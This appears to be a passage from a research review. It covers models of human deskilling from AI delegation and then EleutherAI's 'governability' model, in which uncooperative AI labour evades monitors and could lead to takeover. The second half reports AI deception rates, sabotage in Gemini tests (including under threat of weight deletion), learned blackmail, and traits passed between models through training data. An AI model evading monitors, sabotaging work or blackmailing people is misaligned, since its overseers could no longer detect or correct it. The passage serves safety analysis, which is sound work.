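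When people choose how much to delegate, falling skill makes the AI look better by comparison. They delegate more, practise less and lose more skill. This reinforcing loop creates two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with no skill and full delegation. Between them is a saddle point, a balance as precarious as a ball at the top of a mountain pass. Delegation stays constant only if the person is exactly as good as the AI, so the saddle is at $\theta = \theta_a$. Putting that into the skill equation gives the level of delegation there:

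$$p^{\dagger} = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and an AI skill of 0.5, this is $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or one third. The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through the saddle. Two people who both have a skill of 0.4 and adjust their delegation at the rate $\kappa = 3$ start on opposite sides of this boundary if one delegates 20% of tasks and the other 30%. Both delegate more at first, because the AI is better than they are. The person who started at 20% still gets enough practice to overtake the AI, then delegates less and less and approaches full skill. The other person's skill rises to about 0.43 and then declines towards zero.

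### What better AI does to the boundary

Better AI moves the saddle to a lower level of delegation, as this table shows for two strengths of forgetting.

| AI skill | Delegation at the saddle, $\Delta = 2$ | Delegation at the saddle, $\Delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 18% |

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never slopes downwards, so less skilled people can't safely delegate more than more skilled people can. If the AI's skill is 0.9 and $\Delta = 2$, anyone with a skill of 0.9 or less who delegates more than about 5% of tasks will eventually lose all their skill.

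Better AI also hides the loss of skill for longer. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and never uses AI takes about 15 times as long to reach 0.9 as to reach 0.5. Until they reach 0.9, a colleague who delegates to an AI with a skill of 0.9 can look like the better worker.

This version of the model assumes that an unused skill fades to zero. A more general version sets a minimum skill level. Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who learn by studying the AI's answers. If that learning is as strong as forgetting, someone who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9 settles at a skill of 0.45. The model still had two basins when they added random noise, included several skills, or used a different measure of error.

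All these variants assume that people delegate according to performance. Chess is a counterexample, since people still practise even though computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s. They enjoy the game, and tournaments ban computer help. Few insurers have a similar reason to pay adjusters to work unaided. Huang and Vishnoi's model also assumes that people don't look ahead. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead models a decision-maker who weighs today's productivity against later loss of skill. It separates the part of an AI tool's benefit that grows with the worker's expertise from the part that doesn't. Where the first part is large, an employer has a selfish reason to protect skill, because losing it would also make the AI less useful.

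### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a bolder claim, that human capability collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85. Their title comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilise the balance between prey and predators. They write human capability as $H$, delegation as $D$ and AI capability as $K$, where 1 means the level of a human expert:

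$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

People learn at the rate $\alpha$ from the tasks they keep and forget at the rate $\beta$ as they delegate. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 lets someone with no skill start learning again. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when the average delegation in the population, $\bar{D}$, is higher.

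Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at each of 50 levels of AI capability, with 50 runs per level. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80, then fell steeply.

| AI capability | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

In the equations, the high-skill state loses its stability only when $K$ reaches 1, and there is no threshold at 0.85. Near full skill, a small amount of delegation grows at the rate $\gamma(K-1)$, which is negative whenever $K$ is below 1, so the delegation dies out. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and explain the earlier collapse by random fluctuations, which push people across the boundary between the basins.

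But the result also depends on the starting point. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With the paper's baseline rates ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$) and no noise, the saddle for $K = 0.85$ is at a capability of about 0.94 and delegation of about 9%. The simulated people start with less skill and delegate more than that, so they would lose their skill even without noise. A population that started at a capability of 0.95 and delegated 2% of its tasks would keep its skill even at $K = 0.90$. The figure of 0.85 therefore applies to one starting population and is not a general limit on AI capability.

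Park and colleagues report that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they change their assumptions. One of those assumptions is "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do. They set it at 0.7 and use it to explain why calculators did little harm. Scope appears in neither equation, so readers cannot check its effect from the equations alone.

More seriously, Park and colleagues' own equation does not support their claim that the loss would be practically irreversible. They say that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 units of time to get back to a skill level of 0.5, even with AI removed. Solving the equation gives about 92, because relearning speeds up as skill returns. A unit could be a week or a month, depending on the skill, so recovery would take roughly two to eight years, not the "centuries" the paper suggests for a society that delegates for a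 decade. People in the model stay dependent mainly because AI remains better than they are and they keep delegating to it.

The dispute over 0.85 matters less as AI improves. Park and colleagues estimate $K$ by dividing AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by expert human scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Exam scores probably overstate competence at real work. But for any task where AI matches the best experts, even the noise-free equations have no stable high-skill state. Huang and Vishnoi's model has the same property once AI performs a task perfectly. People would then keep the skill only if they had some reason to practise other than doing the task better.

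### What the deskilling studies measured

The evidence that AI use can reduce unaided performance is better than the evidence for a threshold. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in maths practice by about 48%, but those students later scored 17% below a control group in an exam without AI. Students who used a version with guardrails, which according to Park and colleagues gave hints instead of answers, improved even more during practice and showed no significant deficit in the exam.

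The trial shows that the design of an AI tool can determine whether it harms learning. The students scored below classmates who had practised without AI, which could mean they learned less and doesn't show that they forgot anything. Park and colleagues nevertheless treat the 17% gap as a loss of existing skill.

Park and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose rate of finding adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) fell by 21% when they worked without AI after 12 weeks of using it. This is closer to real deskilling because these doctors already had the skill, though changes in patients or workload over the same period could also have contributed. HCAMag's *Skill decay*, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, mentions a 6% fall in clinicians' unaided detection of tumours within three months. The two figures probably describe the same result, since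 a drop of 6 percentage points from a starting rate of about 29% is a relative fall of 21%.

The evidence on pilots is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, which they convert into a 38% fall in average capability over 240 months. But a pilot who narrowly fails a test may have lost very little skill. They also note that pilots retained their manual flying skills well, so automation seems to have affected some parts of the job much more than others. They similarly turn a correlation of −0.68 between satellite navigation use and spatial memory into a 30% decline over three years, but a correlation measures how closely two things vary together and can't by itself show how far either fell.

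For each of these four cases, Park and colleagues calculate the forgetting rate as

$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{t}.$$

The students' 17% decline over four sessions gives a $\beta$ of 0.047 per session, and the endoscopists' 21% decline over 12 weeks gives 0.02 per week. Each estimate rests on a single decline, so some value of $\beta$ will always fit perfectly. A straight line or a sudden collapse the day before the test would fit just as well. Park and colleagues concede that their data support the forgetting rates but not the existence of a threshold.

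The main test of the model uses maths scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. However, the test uses each country's rate of internet adoption as the level of delegation, so delegation never responds to students' own skill. The model has two stable states only because of that response. The fit therefore tests only the skill equation, which has one stable state when delegation is fixed. The three parameters also leave out each country's starting score, which is taken from the data. Since the scores stop in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, the fit provides little evidence about AI.

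Other experiments have found effects after brief use. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant, then lost access to it without warning. On the fractions test, they solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up on more problems. Surprise or frustration at losing the assistant could explain some of that gap. Jolakoski and colleagues know of no multi-year record of how sustained AI use changes people's cognition, so it is unclear whether such effects would grow, level off or disappear.

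### Models with other outcomes

Jolakoski and colleagues model how AI can both help and harm human abilities. Their model tracks reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, which support each other. AI weakens reasoning by $h$ and strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by $b$, both measured as multiples of the normal effects. If $b$ is less than $h$, both abilities decline. If $b$ is between $h$ and about $1.89h$, knowledge improves but reasoning declines. If $b$ is above about $1.89h$, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough for both to improve.

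For $h = 0.5$, the results look like this on a scale similar to IQ:

| Benefit $b$ | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

This model can also have a threshold. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears and both abilities keep falling. This requires the drastic assumption that AI's effect at full strength more than cancels that contribution. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the sizes of all these effects rather than estimating them from data. Their work shows that letting AI influence thinking doesn't automatically cause decline, but not which outcome is likely.

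Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that governments also lose skill when they keep responding to visible crises, because this uses up the money and experts they need for long-term planning. For example, an economist who could forecast systemic risks leaves after too many interruptions. Officials then rely more on AI, which further weakens their own judgement. Once human capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it would have to compete for funds with AI systems that already do the work. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to that level within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions and rules that protect attention for high-impact issues delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

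These dates depend on the rates the simulation assumes. Like the threshold of 0.85, they are not forecasts. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Sahoo assumes an initially healthy society. It notes that the share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, mostly before AI assistants became common. If institutions have a threshold, starting closer to it would leave less time before they cross it. But adult literacy is a poor measure of whether a finance ministry can still forecast a crisis.

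### Mandatory practice

The obvious remedy for deskilling is to have people do some of the work themselves. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, judges deskilling the most straightforward to treat of the three harms it compares, at least in principle, because treating it means restoring the lost practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low.

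Park and colleagues simulated rules that required people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with AI capability at 0.90.

| Required practice | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper correctly emphasises that requiring practice on 20% of tasks preserves 92% more capability than no rule. But people who began at about 0.8 still lose more than half their skill, ending at 0.305. The simulations stop after 200 steps, and even that level may not last. In the noise-free equation with the baseline rates, people who practised on 20% of tasks and delegated the rest would eventually keep less than 1% of full skill. They would have to do at least 37.5% of tasks themselves to keep more than a trace.

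Huang and Vishnoi's model implies that some skills need much more practice than others. To keep half of full skill, people must do a share $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$ of the tasks themselves, where $\Delta$ depends on the skill. This share is two thirds if $\Delta = 2$, but only 9% if $\Delta = 0.1$. A single rule for every profession would therefore require too much practice in some and too little in others.

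Concentrating practice may also be better than spreading it out. With $\Delta = 2$, if every adjuster at an insurer practises on one claim in five, they all end up with a skill of 0.11. If one adjuster in five does every claim without AI and the others do none, the insurer spends the same amount of time on practice but keeps some adjusters who approach full skill. Ten of these specialists, assessing 160 claims each, could also complete the 1,600-claim audit needed to detect a £5 bias.

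Another approach is to make delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty to each delegated task, which could represent an employer's rule or a person's concern about losing skill. A penalty of 0.15 makes an AI with skill 0.9 only as attractive as one with skill 0.6. With $\Delta = 2$, the penalty raises delegation at the saddle from 5% to 25%.

Any such rule needs a way to tell whether it works. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their score by the time between tests. For example, an insurance adjuster who judges 80% of test claims correctly one January and 74% the next has lost six percentage points in a year, a decline that AI-assisted work could hide completely.

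Preserving human skill doesn't guarantee that people will add anything when they work with AI. In Di Santi and Florida's simulations, even when people lost no skill, the human and AI together didn't outperform the better of the two alone until the model included a way for human skill to improve the joint result. An employer could design work so that human skill has this effect. For example, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests asking experts to give detailed reasons for their judgements, which may keep them from approving an AI's answer without thinking, and giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability.

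### When lost skill becomes lost control

Many people can no longer do long division quickly, but they haven't lost control of their calculators. Chin and colleagues regard delegation as harmless when the system is reliable and few important situations require the lost skill. Oversight is an important situation, but it doesn't always require that skill.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes easy checks from open-ended ones. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Someone who had forgotten how to find factors could still supervise a machine that finds them. But judging whether a long argument is sound requires much of the knowledge needed to write one. The paper adds that people without that knowledge may not realise that an answer needs checking.

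A clerk can confirm that an insurer's claims system paid the amount it approved, but judging whether it was right to refuse a claim for water damage requires knowing how pipes fail and what the policy covers. If the insurer's adjusters lose this knowledge, the insurer loses control over the fairness of its refusals, unless a regulator, a court or an independent assessor still has the skill and can get the refusals changed. The models of delegation track an individual's skill or a population's average skill, but a few experts may be enough for oversight even if the average collapses.

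*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which automating routine work removes the experience that used to turn beginners into experts. Suppose an insurer has 30 adjusters, evenly spread across 30-year careers, and stops hiring trainees. One adjuster retires each year, so only half are left after 15 years. Those who remain have lost no skill, so tests of individual skill would show no decline, and requiring them to practise would not replace those who retired.

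Even without a single competent adjuster, the insurer wouldn't lose all control at once. It could still limit what it spends on claims, compare its refusal rate with those of its rivals, or switch to another supplier's system. It would keep control of its costs long after it had lost the ability to tell whether it was treating claimants fairly.

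## AI systems that build their successors: the governability model

If people lose the skill to judge an AI system's work, they will need other AI systems to judge it. Those systems may also help build the next generation, so a fault in one generation could weaken the oversight of the next. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published David Johnston's mathematical model of this risk, which he framed as a question of AI "governability". Under the model's central estimates, about a quarter of the AI labour that builds new AI ends up working against human oversight. Fairly small changes to those estimates lead to a full takeover, while larger changes keep the problem small.

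### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

The governability model covers only the AI labour used to build more AI, which it divides into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems. Uncooperative labour resists or evades oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. EleutherAI classifies labour by task rather than by AI model, so an AI model that undermines oversight in 5% of its tasks puts 5% of its labour in the uncooperative pool. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature audit would flag it in hindsight.

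New uncooperative labour can come from leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that well-meaning human or AI developers produce by accident. Suppose a well-behaved AI writes coding exercises to train its successor, and a few of the exercises give full marks to programs that cheat. The successor may learn to cheat. If it then writes exercises that teach the next AI to cheat, the behaviour has started to propagate itself. In the governability model, leakage can only increase uncooperative labour, because careless work is unlikely to make a system easier to oversee.

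People and cooperative AI also build monitors, and developers repair the misbehaviour these monitors detect, for example by retraining a model or filtering its output. Uncooperative AI works on evading the monitors. Monitoring also gets harder without evasion, because an automated research organisation is harder to check than an assistant that does a few well-defined jobs.

### A clock that counts growth

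The model measures time by how much AI labour has grown. If $A$ is the amount of AI labour and $A_0$ is the starting amount, then time is $\sigma = \ln(A/A_0)$, and AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit. EleutherAI estimates that AI labour doubles every five months, which makes one unit about seven months.

This clock avoids the need to forecast how fast AI will progress. Suppose the uncooperative pool grows at the rate $\Lambda A F_u$ and the cooperative pool at the rate $\Lambda A F_c$. The speed $\Lambda$ is the same for both, while $F_u$ and $F_c$ describe how new production splits between them. Let $F = F_u + F_c$, and let $u$ be the uncooperative share of all AI labour. The clock then advances at the rate $\Lambda F$, while the share changes at the rate $\Lambda(F_u - uF)$. Dividing the second rate by the first gives

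$$\frac{du}{d\sigma} = \frac{F_u}{F} - u.$$

The speed of progress has cancelled out, so society follows the same path whether progress is fast or slow, and only the time taken differs. The fraction $F_u/F$ is the uncooperative share of new production. The overall uncooperative share rises when new production is less cooperative than existing labour, and falls when it is more cooperative.

Developers also retire old models. To allow for this, EleutherAI multiplies the right-hand side by a turnover rate $\gamma$ of 1.75, which makes the share change faster but doesn't affect where it settles.

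### The equations

Let $h$ be the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, and $f$ the fraction of uncooperative labour that repairs intercept. The leakage rate $k$ is the fraction of well-meant work that produces uncooperative labour by accident. The self-propagation rate $r$ compares how well uncooperative and cooperative labour reproduce themselves, with 1 meaning equally well. The central estimates use the same leakage rate for people and AI, which simplifies the equations to

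$$G = k(1-u+h) + ru$$

$$F_u = (1-f)\,G$$

$$F = 1-u+h+ru-d f G$$

$$\frac{du}{d\sigma} = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F}-u\right).$$

$G$ is the total new uncooperative labour from leakage and self-propagation, before any repair. Repairs intercept a fraction $f$ of $G$. They destroy a share $d$ of what they intercept, as when a filter discards an output, and turn the rest into cooperative labour, as when retraining corrects a model. Human labour stays constant, so $h$ halves every time AI labour doubles.

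Another three equations determine how much misbehaviour developers can see and repair. They track misbehaviour that monitors cover but developers have not yet repaired ($b$), misbehaviour that they have repaired ($s$), and the build-up of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice ($e$):

$$\frac{db}{d\sigma} = \frac{c_m(1-u+h)}{F} - \rho b - b$$

$$\frac{ds}{d\sigma} = \rho b - s$$

$$\frac{de}{d\sigma} = c_0 + \frac{a\,c_m u}{F} - e$$

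People and cooperative AI extend the monitors' coverage at a rate set by $c_m$, and repairs move misbehaviour from $b$ to $s$ at the rate $\rho$. The constant $c_0$ represents the difficulty that comes with growth alone, and $a$ is how productive uncooperative labour is at evasion compared with cooperative labour at monitoring. Each equation's final term appears because growth spreads existing monitors, repairs and evasion methods over more AI labour. Observability is $O = (b+s)/(b+s+e)$, and the intercepted fraction is $f = s/(b+s+e)$.

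### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range considered |
|---|---|---|
| True uncooperative share today | 5% | 0.1% to 67% |
| Observability today | 50% | 30% to 90% |
| Leakage, $k$ | 0.062 | 0.006 to 0.95 |
| Self-propagation, $r$ | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| Evasion relative to monitoring, $a$ | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 |
| Repair rate, $\rho$ | 1.27 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Share of intercepted labour destroyed, $d$ | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1 |
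| Human labour relative to AI labour today, $h$ | 5 | fixed |

EleutherAI divides an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% by an observability of 50% to get a true uncooperative share of 5%. It bases the observed rate on figures from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that monitors reading the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking judged it deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, EleutherAI takes a rate of about 4.8% from the original GPT-5 system card. In *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage something.

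Neither figure measures quite what the governability model requires. OpenAI counted overconfident answers and invented citations, mostly in conversations that had nothing to do with building AI. Gram's scenarios are closer to AI development, but they were designed to tempt the models, and sabotage fell almost to zero when Lindner and colleagues made the scenarios more realistic and removed the temptations. In one case described in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing a threat to wipe the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. On the other hand, AI development involves hard problems, and the evaluation organisation METR has found that models cheat more on harder ones.

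Nobody has measured observability directly. In experiments where AI agents tried to hide side tasks, monitors caught about 30% to 90% of them, depending on how much the monitors could see. For a decade, organisations have themselves detected only about 43% of break-ins to their computer systems. EleutherAI set observability at 50% based on these figures, and assumed that monitoring currently keeps pace with AI's growing complexity.

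OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. If observed misbehaviour fell from 2.5% to 1.25%, the true share could have halved from 5% to 2.5%, or it could have stayed at 5% while observability fell from 50% to 25%. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at respecting limits, so some of the improvement is probably real.

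The 6.2% leakage figure comes from assuming that the uncooperative share is steady today. EleutherAI estimates that AI speeds up human AI developers by about 20%, so there are five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour. People and cooperative AI together supply 5.95 units, and 6.2% of that is 0.37 units of leakage. The uncooperative pool reproduces another 0.05, for a total of 0.42. Repairs intercept 28% of this, leaving 0.30 units, which is about 5% of the total production of about 5.9 units and matches the existing share.

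Solving for this balance exactly gives a leakage rate of about 0.061. If misbehaviour is instead falling as fast as OpenAI's deception figures suggest, the same formula gives 0.052, and the share would settle near 19% rather than 25%.

The repair rate comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models. When Anthropic gave successive models the same audit, their misbehaviour scores halved about every four months. Dividing the five-month doubling time for AI labour by this half-life gives a ratio of roughly 1.27.

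The other estimates rest mostly on judgement. EleutherAI sets self-propagation at 1 partly because either pool could copy the other's methods of producing successors. It sets evasion at 2 because an uncooperative system may not survive being caught, and so has more reason to try hard than a monitor does. It sees no strong reason why evasion shouldn't be 10.

### The long-run balance

As AI labour grows, human labour becomes negligible and $h$ approaches zero. Suppose monitoring has also settled, so that $b$, $s$ and $e$ no longer change. The equation for $s$ then gives $s = \rho b$, which means that repairs cover $1.27/2.27$, or 56%, of observed misbehaviour. Observability becomes

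$$O = \frac{1-u}{(1-u) + cF + au},$$

where $c = c_0/c_m$ is about 1.012. EleutherAI sets $c$ so that observability would stay at 50% if there were no uncooperative labour.

If the uncooperative share is 10%, cooperative labour leaks $0.062 \times 0.9 = 0.056$ and the uncooperative pool reproduces 0.1, so $G = 0.156$. Observability is 43%, and repairs intercept 56% of the observable part, or 24% of the total. This leaves 0.118 of new uncooperative labour. Repairs destroy some of what they intercept, so total production is 0.974 and the uncooperative share of new production is $0.118/0.974$, or 12.1%. This is more than 10%, so the overall share rises. The same calculation for other shares gives these results.

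| Uncooperative share now | Observability | Intercepted by repairs | Uncooperative share of new production | The share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 26% | 8.2% | rises |
| 10% | 43% | 24% | 12.1% | rises |
| 20% | 37% | 21% | 20.6% | rises slowly |
| 25% | 34% | 19% | 25.0% | rests |
| 40% | 25% | 14% | 39.2% | falls |
| 60% | 16% | 9% | 59.3% | falls |

The share of uncooperative labour settles at about 25.4%. When the share is lower, leakage adds uncooperative labour faster than repairs remove it, so the share rises. It falls when it is above that level, even though the monitors detect less, because there is less cooperative labour left to leak and more misbehaviour to repair.

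The calibration assumes that the uncooperative share is steady at 5% today, but the share rises as AI takes over work from people. People currently do most of the work, so the uncooperative pool's copies of itself make up a tiny part of new production. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a version for general readers, says that current uncooperative behaviour is almost all leakage, and in the calibration leakage supplies 88% of it. Once AI does nearly all the work, self-propagation adds almost as much as leakage even at a share of 5%. Without self-propagation, the share would never rise much above 5%.

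EleutherAI calls a path high-risk if the uncooperative share exceeds 10%, and says the exact level is somewhat arbitrary. The model's equations don't change at 10%. The threshold is a policy choice, and a government could reasonably choose 5% or 15% instead.

The central path also rises to its plateau without a sudden turn. With monitoring settled, the share rises by about 3.7 percentage points per unit of the clock when it is at 10%, one point at 20%, and less than a tenth of a point at 25%. In EleutherAI's full simulation, the share passes 10% when there is about ten times as much AI labour as human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. It doesn't pass 20% until there is thousands of times as much, more than five years after they are equal.

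The plateau lies in the range where EleutherAI trusts the model least. A large uncooperative pool might attack cooperative systems instead of just hiding from them, or produce more misbehaviour than developers can repair. It might also alarm developers into spending more on safety, whereas policy is fixed in the model. So the prediction that the share passes 10% is more credible than the prediction that it stops at 25%.

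### How close the central path is to takeover

Changes to several of the estimates would keep the share below 10%, and changes in the other direction would remove the plateau, so that the share rises to 100%. Each row of this table changes one quantity and leaves the rest at their central values. The middle column gives EleutherAI's results, and the right-hand column comes from solving the long-run equations.

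| Quantity, relative to its central estimate | Needed to stay below 10% | Enough to remove the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | half | 1.3 times |
| Self-propagation | 0.7 times | 1.04 times |
| Monitoring output | 3 times | 0.75 times |
| Repair rate | 6 times | 0.62 times |

The central path is much closer to takeover than to safety. The plateau disappears if uncooperative labour has only a 4% advantage in reproducing itself. This happens at a leakage rate of about 0.08, and EleutherAI's own range for leakage from human developers extends to 0.083.

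This is a bifurcation. At the central estimates, the equations have two stable resting points, at about 25% and 100%. A share below about 93% moves towards the lower one, and a share above that boundary moves towards 100%. As leakage rises, the lower resting point and the boundary move towards each other. They meet at a share of about 55% when leakage reaches 0.08, and then both disappear, leaving only the resting point at 100%. Society crosses no threshold on the central path, but it could if one estimate is modestly wrong.

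The equations also have hysteresis. Leakage above 0.08 leads to takeover, but once almost all AI labour is uncooperative, cooperative labour can recover only if leakage falls to about 0.056. This result shouldn't carry much weight, because it assumes that the little cooperative labour left continues to repair the uncooperative majority, which doesn't resist.

Repair alone has limited value because developers can't fix what they haven't seen. Even instant repair would leave the uncooperative share at about 8%. Lower leakage from people or a smaller uncooperative share today would help even less. Either would improve the early years, but the share would later approach the same plateau.

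EleutherAI concludes from the monitoring result that safety needs roughly three times as much investment, which assumes that three times the money buys three times the monitoring. But when comparing its model with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company loses control of its systems, EleutherAI treats it as plausible that safety research output grows with the square root of spending. Tripling the monitoring would then cost nine times as much. In the same comparison, EleutherAI sets leakage at 0.9 to represent the scenario's misaligned AI, and finds that developers would need 30 times as much monitoring and repair to hold the share to just over 10%.

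The plateau also depends on the share of intercepted labour that repairs destroy rather than redirect. With leakage held at 0.062, the plateau is about 19% if repairs destroy none of this labour and 37% if they destroy all of it, although EleutherAI reports that the share has only a weak effect. The plateau is lower when labour is redirected because that labour strengthens the cooperative pool, whereas destroyed labour strengthens neither pool.

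The speed of AI progress affects the outcome even though the model measures time by the growth of AI labour. If AI labour doubled every three months and developers still took four months to halve known misbehaviour, the repair rate would fall from 1.27 to 0.76. With the central leakage rate, there would then be no plateau. Recalculating leakage to fit today's 5% share would restore the plateau, but at about 37%. The speed of progress cancels out only if repairs speed up along with everything else, and some repairs depend on people who can't work any faster.

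### What the 35% figure means

To see how the uncertainties combine, EleutherAI ran the model many times, each time drawing seven quantities at random from wide ranges. It rejected draws in which observability would now be changing by more than ten percentage points a year, which loosely ties long-run observability to today's level. In 35% of the remaining runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%.

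Among worlds that ended above 20%, the fastest tenth passed that level at about the time AI labour equalled human labour, while the slowest quarter passed it only after AI labour exceeded 200 times human labour. Another 12% of the high-risk worlds settled between 10% and 20%. Observed misbehaviour usually rose with the true share, but not reliably enough to show that a path was safe. All these paths are smooth because the model keeps rates such as leakage constant. A sudden jump in leakage would make failure abrupt.

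The 35% depends heavily on the ranges used for the draws, so it shouldn't be read as society's chance of staying safe. EleutherAI's central estimate for self-propagation is 1, but the draws range from 0.85 to 1.35, with a midpoint of 1.10. About three fifths of that range is above 1.04, the level that removes the plateau when everything else is at its central value. A range of the same width centred on 1 would put about two fifths of the draws above that level. The draws also include a tail, 18% of the total, in which leakage is at least 0.22, more than three times the central estimate. EleutherAI included this tail to represent worlds in which alignment is very hard.

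### Does misbehaviour propagate itself?

The central result depends most on the assumption that all observed misbehaviour propagates to later systems. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is not true today, when most misbehaviour propagates weakly or not at all. An overconfident answer in a chat, for example, usually doesn't affect later systems. EleutherAI makes the assumption because it expects misbehaviour to propagate more effectively as AI takes over more of AI development.

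If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5%, much less than a tenth of 25%, because a small pool produces little evasion and adds little to itself. The outcome is also less fragile. At a tenth of the central leakage rate, a 10% advantage in self-propagation raises the final share only to a little over 2%, whereas the same advantage would cause takeover on the central path.

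The Gemini audits give some reason to favour the lower figures. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* attributes much of the sabotage to overeagerness, in which models played a role too intensely or pursued a goal too hard. It concludes that current Gemini models do not appear to be "coherently misaligned". Overeager systems might still teach their successors to be overeager, but they are unlikely to try to evade monitors as the governability model assumes.

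There is some evidence that unwanted traits can pass from one model to another. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts and varied which model wrote the answers. When the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, Flash learned to doubt that the year was 2026 and to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both behaviours were much less common when the answers came from other companies' models. Removing the prompts most closely linked to each trait had almost no effect, because Flash picked up similar behaviour from the rest of the data.

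This supports the idea that misbehaviour can survive an attempt at repair, but traits differ in how they carry over from teacher to student. The student committed blackmail more often than its teacher and doubted the date less often. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on the teacher. A single self-propagation rate for all uncooperative behaviour is therefore a crude summary.

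Another possible but less obvious route is through training data that one model writes for another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism is unclear and that many of the traits were very simple.

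This route may also matter less than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it was sensitive to details such as the instructions before each prompt. Google DeepMind's results probably have a different cause, because hidden signals of this kind seem to require a teacher and student that start from the same initial model, and DeepMind's did not.

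In all these experiments, people chose which model would teach the next one. EleutherAI still counts this kind of inheritance as propagation, because a trait can persist just by being part of the models that developers build on. But the experiments followed traits for only one generation, and the governability model depends on what happens over many.

A low average reproduction rate might not stay low, because the traits that spread best make up more of the pool over time. Suppose half of all uncooperative behaviour reproduces at a rate of 0.5 per generation and the other half at 1.1. The average is 0.8, so the pool shrinks at first. After five generations, almost all of the first kind has gone, the average has risen to 1.09, and the pool is growing. The average alone would have reassured a developer at the start, but measuring each trait separately could have shown which to repair first.

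## What recorded failures of automated systems show

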